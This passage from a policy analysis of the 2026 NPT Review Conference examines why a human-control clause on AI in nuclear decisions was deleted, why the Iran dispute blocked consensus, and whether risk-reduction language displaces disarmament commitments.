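The United States and Russia opposed no first use, while China, which has promoted it for decades, was open to changing the wording. CND Salisbury's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026), from a local British disarmament group, credits China and other no-first-use campaigners with getting the call into the zero draft. After Rev. 1, the Arms Control Association predicted that Viet would have to remove the call. The evidence that he did so in Rev. 2 is somewhat weak. A reader's comment under one of Elbahtimy's articles quotes the sentence as struck out, and the paragraph numbers in the comparison leave no room for it.

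The United States argued throughout the conference that New START's two-country framework was no longer relevant. Viet seems to have tried to accommodate this in Rev. 1 by calling on all five to "multilateralize" arms control. China promptly complained, because it does not want to join such talks. As of 15 May, none of the five had publicly objected to the request that Russia and the United States keep to the old limits, but six days later that request was deleted along with every other reference to the treaty.

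The alert-level clause was in a list that also included suggested procedures for giving leaders more time to decide. In Rev. 2, the five nuclear-weapon states were to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war". Rev. 3 changed this to exploring voluntary measures and added that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures", much the same point China's ambassador had made at the 2022 conference.

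The deletions therefore served all five in some way, and this is probably why the result looks coordinated. Some of it was. But each government could also get rid of what it disliked most by objecting to it, and the combined effect on the text would have been much the same. (Whether this supports the complaint that risk reduction is displacing disarmament is the subject of the next section.)

### Why the conference failed

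AI had nothing to do with the final failure, as far as anyone has reported. The main dispute was about Iran.

Viet had tried to give each side something in the zero draft. One paragraph expressed concern over the IAEA Board of Governors' finding that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. Another noted "grave concerns" about the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, which the United States and Israel had bombed in 2025 and 2026. Iran objected to the first paragraph and the United States to the second. In Rev. 1, Viet removed the paragraph on the attacks and the mention of the Board's finding, but kept a call for Iran to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Iran still refused to accept a document that mentioned concerns about its programme by name.

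By Rev. 3, the draft included the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Every non-nuclear-weapon state accepts the same legal obligation by joining the treaty, but the draft applied it to Iran alone, at the insistence of the United States, which had recently bombed Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation would not give up language faulting Iran, and that Iran would not accept it, especially in a draft that did not mention the attacks.

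In the final draft this paragraph, number 15, was the only one in brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Viet had removed other obstacles overnight by dropping a paragraph on North Korea and another on safety at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently because of Russian objections, and one on the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries. Russia had blocked the 2022 document over Zaporizhzhia, so he had good reason to be careful. Japan, South Korea and several European states were very unhappy with the deletions.

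Delegates spent most of 22 May waiting. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that Viet had two options when the plenary resumed at about five in the afternoon. He could put a text forward for adoption, which would force either Iran or the United States to block it publicly, depending on what he did with paragraph 15. Or he could announce that there was no agreement and spare them both. He chose the second. "No one [state] blocked consensus", he told reporters afterwards, because he had never asked for a decision. He said he wanted to stay neutral.

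The American delegate said that his country had been ready to join a consensus on Rev. 4 and that Iran had held the treaty's members hostage. Iran's delegate said that 168 students had died in their classrooms on 28 February, at the start of what he called a second war of aggression.

The sentence about Iran was not the only reason the agreement failed. Viet called it "a very important reason" but also mentioned difficulties with other sections. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026) notes that many delegations used their closing remarks to complain about the final draft. Elbahtimy thinks that other disputes could also have blocked the agreement, and that even the treaty's traditional supporters had become fairly indifferent to whether it passed. Viet had weakened the text to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which gave the other states less reason to fight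 for it.

Removing the human control clause therefore achieved nothing. Keeping it would probably not have helped either, because paragraph 15 would have remained. The parties never voted on human control or adopted a text without it, so no delegation can claim that the conference rejected the principle. Supporters can take the wording of Rev. 2 to the next meeting, although they will now expect Russia to object.

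### The sessions on national reports

Because of the failure, the parties also lost a more practical way of dealing with promises about AI. In Rev. 3 Viet proposed that Review Conferences set aside one plenary session for each of the five nuclear-weapon states, where the other parties could discuss that state's national report with it in person. The UN's disarmament office would collect questions beforehand and circulate them. Elbahtimy considered this the most concrete element in the draft, and one that the five had been reluctant to accept.

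It might have done more for human control than the deleted clause, since Russia and the United States had made their 2026 promises in these reports. New Zealand could have asked the American delegation whether its promise to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" applies to software that discards radar tracks. Mexico could have asked Russia what a "decisive" role for human judgement rules out.

The proposal would not have let anyone inspect a command centre, and a government could still have given an empty answer or cited national security. But more than a hundred delegations could have learned something even from an evasive reply to a written question, and the five nuclear-weapon states would have had to prepare for questions they can currently ignore.

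Viet weakened this in the final draft as well. The sessions would be held only in the next review cycle instead of permanently, and he dropped the requirement for "interactive discussion". They would also be in a "private plenary", an undefined term that Elbahtimy thinks probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations. New Zealand might then have heard Washington's answer without the public learning it.

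After the rest of the text had failed, the United States tried to save paragraphs 37 to 43, on strengthening the review process, by proposing to move them into a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia opposed the move and China objected to separating one part of a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either. China and Russia had both opposed closer scrutiny of the five nuclear-weapon states earlier in the review cycle, so their objections were probably not only about procedure.

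The parties did agree on a calendar that day. The next Preparatory Committee opens in Vienna in 2028, followed by sessions in Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030. The Vienna session will be the first chance in the review process to bring back either the human control clause or the sessions on national reports.

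## The complaint that risk talk displaces disarmament

As the human control clause disappeared from the 2026 drafts, the general language on risk reduction grew. According to the United Nations, the final draft had fuller wording than the first on crisis communications, contacts between armed forces and voluntary measures against miscalculation, but less on eliminating nuclear weapons. Many non-nuclear-weapon states had warned of such a shift for years. They suspect that the nuclear-weapon states talk about managing nuclear danger to avoid discussing giving up their weapons.

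Delegates and campaigners often make several claims at once when they say this, and each claim needs different evidence:

- Substitution: the nuclear-weapon states offer measures against risk in place of reductions.
- Legitimation: standards for "responsible" possession imply a right to possess.
- Conditionality: the nuclear-weapon states make disarmament wait for a better security climate.
- Crowding out: new subjects such as AI use up meeting time and space in the text.

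A promise of human control is a risk-reduction measure, so all four claims could apply to it. Yet many of the states that complain also want the promise. In the United Nations transcript of 1 May 2026, Costa Rica's delegate calls human control over nuclear use "both a legal obligation and a strategic imperative", and adds in the next sentence, "Managing risk does not absolve the obligation to disarm." Chile, El Salvador and Nepal also demanded human control and criticized the lack of disarmament.

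### Substitution

Colombia told the same meeting that risk-reduction measures work temporarily but do not replace the duty to eliminate nuclear weapons. Thailand said they could only complement disarmament, and Nepal said much the same about arms control. The New Agenda Coalition gave the fullest argument in its 2024 working paper. It accepts that risk reduction has "a role", but holds that "claims to be able to manage nuclear risks permanently are illusory", because too many of their causes are beyond anyone's control. Its examples include false alarms, accidents in complex systems and governments that misread each other.

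The word "permanently" is important here, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% every year. After about 70 years, the chance that one has happened reaches 50%. If governments halve the yearly risk, it takes about 140 years to reach the same point. So risk reduction is worth a great deal in this example, since it buys 70 years, but it only postpones the problem unless somebody uses the time to disarm. (Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely changes from year to year.)

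The coalition also lists human fallibility among the dangers, and argues that people are bad at judging probabilities in complex systems. It does not apply this argument to AI, but the argument fairly clearly implies that a promise of human control leaves the decision with fallible people, as it has been since 1945.

The nuclear-weapon states reply that lower risk prepares the ground for arms control. The P3 said on 1 May that measures such as launch notifications help to avoid miscalculation and "lay the foundation for further arrangements". This argument is sensible. A government that fears a surprise attack wants forces that can survive one and fire quickly, and it will be reluctant to give any of them up. Launch notifications remove one source of that fear. They also get rival militaries used to exchanging data, which any treaty on numbers would require. Britain makes a similar case for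 its technical work, including a ten-year partnership with the United States, Norway and Sweden on how to verify disarmament. Reducing risk also matters in the meantime, because a nuclear war would be far worse than a delay in disarming.

This argument has some historical support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969. But that sequence does not prove that the hotline led to the talks, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

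Other states defend risk reduction without defending the pace of disarmament. Switzerland said that risk reduction "is not a substitute for nuclear disarmament", but that governments urgently need to reduce the danger of accidents, misperception and unauthorised use while the weapons exist. It announced that more than 40 states would support a joint statement on the subject. Italy called the choice between risk reduction and disarmament a "false dichotomy", arguing that risk reduction could also build the trust that disarmament talks need. Spain, speaking as a member of the Stockholm Initiative, called that group's measures the best option for both lowering risk and advancing disarmament.

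These states are right that a government can, in principle, pursue both risk reduction and disarmament. The two also overlap. Opatowski (2026), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a compendium from the UN's disarmament research institute, begins its catalogue of risk-reduction measures with cuts in stockpiles and deployments. The New Agenda Coalition's own proposals for the period before elimination include no first use and taking weapons off high alert. The Non-Aligned Movement has had to defend its own proposal on no first use against the same complaint. CND Salisbury reports that the movement's paper calls the policy "an interim measure", after some states outside the movement worried that promoting it might detract from disarmament.

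The complaint makes most sense as a warning about measures that leave arsenals as they are. Some analysts recommend concentrating on these measures for now. Mattelaer (2026), writing for a Brussels research centre just before the conference, judged an ambitious disarmament outcome unlikely and proposed a "minimal agenda" for preserving the treaty. It included non-proliferation, peaceful uses, transparency, risk reduction and open dialogue, but not disarmament. This is a reasonable plan for getting through a bad period, but it is also roughly what the critics fear, and Mattelaer's list includes no indication of when the period would end.

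The best evidence that governments are substituting risk talk for disarmament is in the final draft. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin "negotiations on disarmament" or to pursue discussions urgently. The replacement text called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue". According to the Arms Control Association's *What the NPT RevCon Tells Us About the Nuclear Disarmament Deficit* (2026), this dialogue was meant to "enhance confidence and reduce strategic risks", and the State Department has since presented the conference's discussions of it as a success. The United States therefore helped remove a commitment to negotiate and then claimed credit for agreeing to talk about risk, which is very close to what the complainants describe.

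It is hard to call this substitution, though, because the nuclear-weapon states have not supplied much risk reduction either. In place of disarmament, non-nuclear-weapon states have mostly received the prospect of talks among the five. President Trump met President Xi in Beijing during the conference, but the Arms Control Association says that they discussed neither risk reduction nor arms control. The American delegate said on 1 May that the United States had just put concrete proposals on transparency and risk reduction to the other four, but the five have announced no agreement on them.

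Talks among the five nuclear-weapon states could also displace bilateral ones. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit*, a statement to the conference, argues, as Kimball does, that five-way talks should not replace direct American talks with Russia and with China, though the association would welcome five-way talks if they produced results.

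### Legitimation

The objection to "responsible" possession is partly legal. On 1 May, Chile and El Salvador both rejected the idea that the treaty lets the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons for good. One could conclude that it does, because it recognises the five and has had no end date since 1995. Palestine's delegate said that possession "is not an entitlement". Nepal went further and said that "responsible" possession, deterrence and nuclear sharing were "neither acceptable nor legitimate" because they preserved an unjust status quo.

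The New Agenda Coalition rejects the distinction between responsible and irresponsible, whether applied to behaviour or to possession. It argues that deterrence always rests on a threat to use nuclear weapons, and that expressing the threat politely does not change the kind of act it is. At the 2024 Preparatory Committee, New Zealand, a member of the coalition, regretted that the chair had included the distinction in his revised summary. South Africa regretted language that, in its view, sought to legitimise deterrence and the stationing of nuclear weapons in other countries, according to the committee's record. At the opening of the 2026 conference, the parties and signatories of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) made the underlying point that nuclear weapons provide no enduring security, in a passage quoted by Reaching Critical Will.

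The P3 say that they remain committed to the "ultimate goal" of eliminating nuclear weapons worldwide. France, which called itself "a responsible nuclear weapons state" on 1 May, also said that since the 1990s it had given up half its arsenal, all its land-based missiles, its Pacific test site and its plants for making fissile material for weapons. On this view, "responsible" describes conduct and confers no right, much as the laws of war require an aggressor to treat prisoners decently without permitting the aggression.

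That comparison answers the complaint about rules, but it is less convincing for titles, because aggressors do not call themselves "responsible aggressors". At the same conference, France was also defending an increase in its arsenal, which its delegation had described as an "upward adjustment". When a state calls itself "responsible" while adding warheads, others can reasonably suspect that the word means more than careful handling.

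The complaint could also apply to human control, because requiring that a human decide on nuclear use assumes that someone might decide to use nuclear weapons. Drafters usually address this by adding that the rule applies only until nuclear weapons are eliminated, as the General Assembly did in 2025 and Viet did in his zero draft. The critics evidently find this good enough. Reaching Critical Will, which wants every state to renounce deterrence, still urges delegations to demand meaningful human control, so it presumably does not think that the demand concedes a right to the weapons.

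The more serious evidence for legitimation comes from wording unrelated to AI. The United Nations reports that the final draft no longer contained the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. In 2010 the parties expressed concern about the consequences of "any use" of these weapons. Sethi and Samudra trace how the 2026 drafts moved from that phrase to "the use" and finally to "nuclear war", which Mexico called an attempt to "trivialise the use of nuclear weapons".

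Sethi and Samudra conclude that the drafters were implicitly accepting some nuclear use, so long as it fell short of a war. They may be reading too much into the text, since condemning nuclear war does not mean approving of more limited nuclear use. But the parties had agreed to the stronger phrase by consensus 16 years earlier. Somebody wanted the narrower one, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason why.

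### Conditionality

In 2024 the Non-Aligned Movement told the Preparatory Committee that disarmament must not depend on the geopolitical climate, and that political and security factors were no pretext for disregarding it. Cuba complained that new proposals in the chair's summary made disarmament conditional on such factors. In 2026 Brazil answered those who say the time is wrong for disarmament: "There is no such thing as geopolitical determinism or a perfect political context." The New Agenda Coalition argues that arms control matters most in a crisis, and that negotiating could itself rebuild trust.

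The coalition objected to the phrase "strategic risk reduction" for the same reason. According to Sethi and Samudra, the early drafts of 2026 presented nuclear risk reduction as something that would eventually lead to elimination, and the final draft recast it as "strategic" risk reduction. The coalition called this a "speculative approach" that would let the nuclear-weapon states attach further conditions whenever they chose. It said that disarmament could not wait for "so-called strategic stability".

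The choice between "nuclear risk" and "strategic risk" matters for disarmament. "Nuclear risk" suggests the danger that somebody will use a nuclear weapon, which governments can reduce by having fewer weapons or keeping them less ready to fire. "Strategic risk" usually refers to the whole military relationship between rivals, including missile defence, conventional missiles, satellites and now AI. A government can nearly always find something unstable in that relationship. If disarmament has to wait for stability, the government that judges whether the relationship is stable also decides when its own obligation to disarm begins.

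The five nuclear-weapon states had already promised to reduce "strategic risks" in their joint statement of January 2022, but in 2026 the parties as a whole were being asked to adopt those states' term. Other edits also moved the text towards the nuclear-weapon states' position. The final draft mentioned the undertaking of 2000 to eliminate nuclear arsenals only as a past commitment, qualified by the words "in accordance with Article VI". It also "called on" states to implement that article, where an earlier version had "urged" them to.

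The clearest example is the wording on dialogue. In the passage that Kimball quotes, dialogue among the five "could facilitate future arms control discussions, and help progress towards nuclear disarmament". This describes discussions and progress only as possible results, whereas Article VI commits the parties to pursue negotiations.

Some nuclear-weapon states are open about their conditions for disarmament. Britain told the conference that it pursues disarmament "in a way that is responsive to the security environment". The American delegate said, "We will not negotiate from a position of weakness and unreciprocated restraint." China still wants the largest arsenals to shrink first. On 1 May both China and the P3 tied disarmament to "undiminished security for all", one of the few phrases that Washington and Beijing still share. Ireland had said in 2024 that the phrase had no basis in international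 law.

The argument that disarmament depends on security conditions deserves serious consideration. Australia, which does not believe in preconditions, pointed out that the treaty's preamble links disarmament to easing tension and strengthening trust. Belgium warned against separating disarmament from the present security situation. Britain observed that disarmament has followed the security environment for 50 years, and the big cuts did come after the Cold War ended. Non-nuclear-weapon states cannot force a frightened government to dismantle its deterrent.

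The history is less one-sided than Britain suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on strategic arms in 1972, while American forces were fighting a North Vietnamese army that Moscow supplied. The preamble describes better relations as a way to make disarmament easier, and Article VI does not require them. The nuclear-weapon states have a strong case that tension makes disarmament harder, but a much weaker one that it suspends the duty to negotiate, especially when their own policies cause much of it.

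Of the four claims, this one has the best support, because it rests on what governments say about themselves rather than on guesses about their motives. AI is a fairly minor part of it so far, but that could change, since Russia has argued that AI in nuclear forces is inseparable from strategic stability. If other states accepted this, they could postpone human control until the international climate improves, which would put risk reduction under the same condition as disarmament.

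### Crowding out

Campaigners have made this claim most directly about transparency. In April Reaching Critical Will wrote that it was hard not to see some nuclear-armed states' willingness to discuss their arsenals as "a disingenuous way to distract from their failure to disarm". The organisation also wants the parties to adopt the reporting proposals of Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland. The two positions are consistent, because a government may accept a useful measure for bad reasons. But the charge is nearly impossible to test because it is about motive.

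Meeting time is easier to measure. Main Committee I, on disarmament, held seven formal meetings in 2026, as many as each of the other two committees, but its subsidiary body held only two, while theirs held three each. These figures come from the United Nations' *(15th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), an automatic transcript. The subsidiary body's two meetings covered Article VI, nuclear disarmament and "measures to avert the danger of nuclear war" together, so risk and disarmament shared the smallest allotment of time given to any subsidiary body. This mildly supports the complaint that risk reduction in general crowds out disarmament.

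AI took up little time in the open debate. Twelve of the 29 prepared speeches in the United Nations transcript of 1 May named AI, usually in three sentences or fewer. Costa Rica was unusual in making it one of three main points. National speeches had a five-minute limit, so even a few sentences on AI displaced something else, but most speakers spent far longer on arsenals, testing and past promises. None of them complained that AI was a distraction. Human control took up one of the zero draft's 107 paragraphs.

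AI was also not one of the main disputes. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 5* (2026) listed the sticking points on disarmament after the first reading of the zero draft. The list included old arguments over nuclear sharing, testing, the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, the TPNW, and whether disarmament makes states safer, but it did not include AI. The New Agenda Coalition had mentioned AI only briefly in 2024, placing it, together with space and cyberspace, tenth in a list of 14 nuclear dangers.

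This evidence is incomplete because the subsidiary bodies met without civil society, as Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 3* (2026) notes, and the negotiations in the last week were mostly closed. Delegations could have spent hours on AI in those meetings, though no account suggests that they did.

The balance between risk reduction and disarmament could shift in the next review cycle. *RevCon ended without consensus risk reduction did not*, from IST, an American think tank developing a secure channel for leaders of nuclear-armed states, calls for crisis communications to become a standing agenda item. Advocates of talks on AI could easily ask for the same. Each request would be reasonable on its own, but a Preparatory Committee has a fixed number of days, and standing items would leave less time for disarmament even when there was nothing new to discuss under them.

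### What displacement would look like

The nuclear-weapon states did not treat the human control clause as a valuable substitute for disarmament. Russia objected to it, the other four apparently accepted its removal, and it disappeared in the same revision as the references to New START and alert levels. If they had been using AI to avoid disarmament, they should have wanted to keep the clause, since it asked for little that they had not already promised and they could have cited it as progress.

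The complaint is better supported for risk reduction in general. Displacement would mean that language on risk replaced language on disarmament, and that the nuclear-weapon states wanted the change. If Kimball's account is right, this happened in the passage on negotiations. The United Nations describes the same shift across the whole text, with more emphasis on dialogue and strategic risk reduction and weaker or missing language on urgency, modernisation and fissile material.

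But some risk-reduction measures also disappeared from the drafts, including no first use and lower alert levels. Both are meant to make nuclear war less likely, and both would require a government to change its plans or the readiness of its forces. The language on dialogue, communication and voluntary steps grew. So risk reduction was not simply replacing disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states were mostly resisting specific obligations on both disarmament and risk reduction, and they could all accept general language on risk instead.

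Human control does not fit this explanation easily, because each of the five nuclear-weapon states had already accepted some version of it. The explanation still works if the objection was to the accompanying talks among all NPT parties rather than to human control itself.

The final draft did keep some disarmament language. It still referred to Article VI and to verification, and it retained its support for the test-ban treaty despite American opposition. A large majority could evidently protect a disarmament clause it cared about enough, even in a text full of risk-reduction language.

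### Would disarmament have advanced without AI?

Talk of AI risk probably isn't what displaced disarmament, because the obstacles of 2026 and the majority's willingness to settle for less were already present in 2022, when AI was barely on the agenda. That year the five nuclear-weapon states rejected proposals for specific, time-bound disarmament commitments behind closed doors, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Outcome Highlights Deficit in Disarmament Diplomacy, Divisions Between Nuclear Rivals*. The Non-Aligned Movement had asked for talks on a phased programme to eliminate nuclear weapons within a set period, but LCNP found no such pathway in the draft. The New Agenda Coalition would still have reluctantly supported the text, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions at the Close of the 2022 NPT Review* (2022).

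The treaties that limited American and Russian weapons also ended for other reasons. Pugwash (2026), an international network of scientists and policy experts, lists the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and New START in 2026. The underlying disputes concerned missile defence, a Russian cruise missile and the war in Ukraine. Leaving AI out of every NPT meeting since 2022 would not have settled any of these disputes.

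In 2000 and 2010, when AI was not competing for attention, the parties agreed on long lists of disarmament steps. Algeria told the 2026 conference that neither list had been implemented. That is a little overstated, because New START entered into force in 2011 and brought real reductions, but most of the larger promises are still unmet. Cameroon's delegate compared the review process to reciting "the same prayers" every five years. If strong disarmament text did not produce disarmament then, losing such text in 2026 may have changed less than one would expect from the argument over it.

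Discussion of AI risk could still displace disarmament work to a smaller extent. Many delegations have only a few diplomats for all disarmament subjects, and Mexico or Switzerland could have spent their hours on AI on security assurances or fissile material instead. Nobody has measured this effect, and it is unclear whether the extra effort would have changed the position of any of the five nuclear-weapon states.

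Talking about AI may also help the case for disarmament. Those who make the complaint already argue from risk, saying that nuclear weapons must be eliminated because people make mistakes and warning systems fail. Reaching Critical Will says that deterrence depends on the existence of nuclear risk, which makes eliminating that risk every state's concern. The possibility that AI could make warning systems fail in new ways fits easily into these arguments. On 1 May, Costa Rica and El Salvador both cited AI as one more reason for elimination.

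Critics most fear that governments might press less hard for reductions after winning a clause on human control, or that the five nuclear-weapon states might cite the clause whenever someone raised Article VI. The parties have never adopted such a clause, so there is no experience to judge by.
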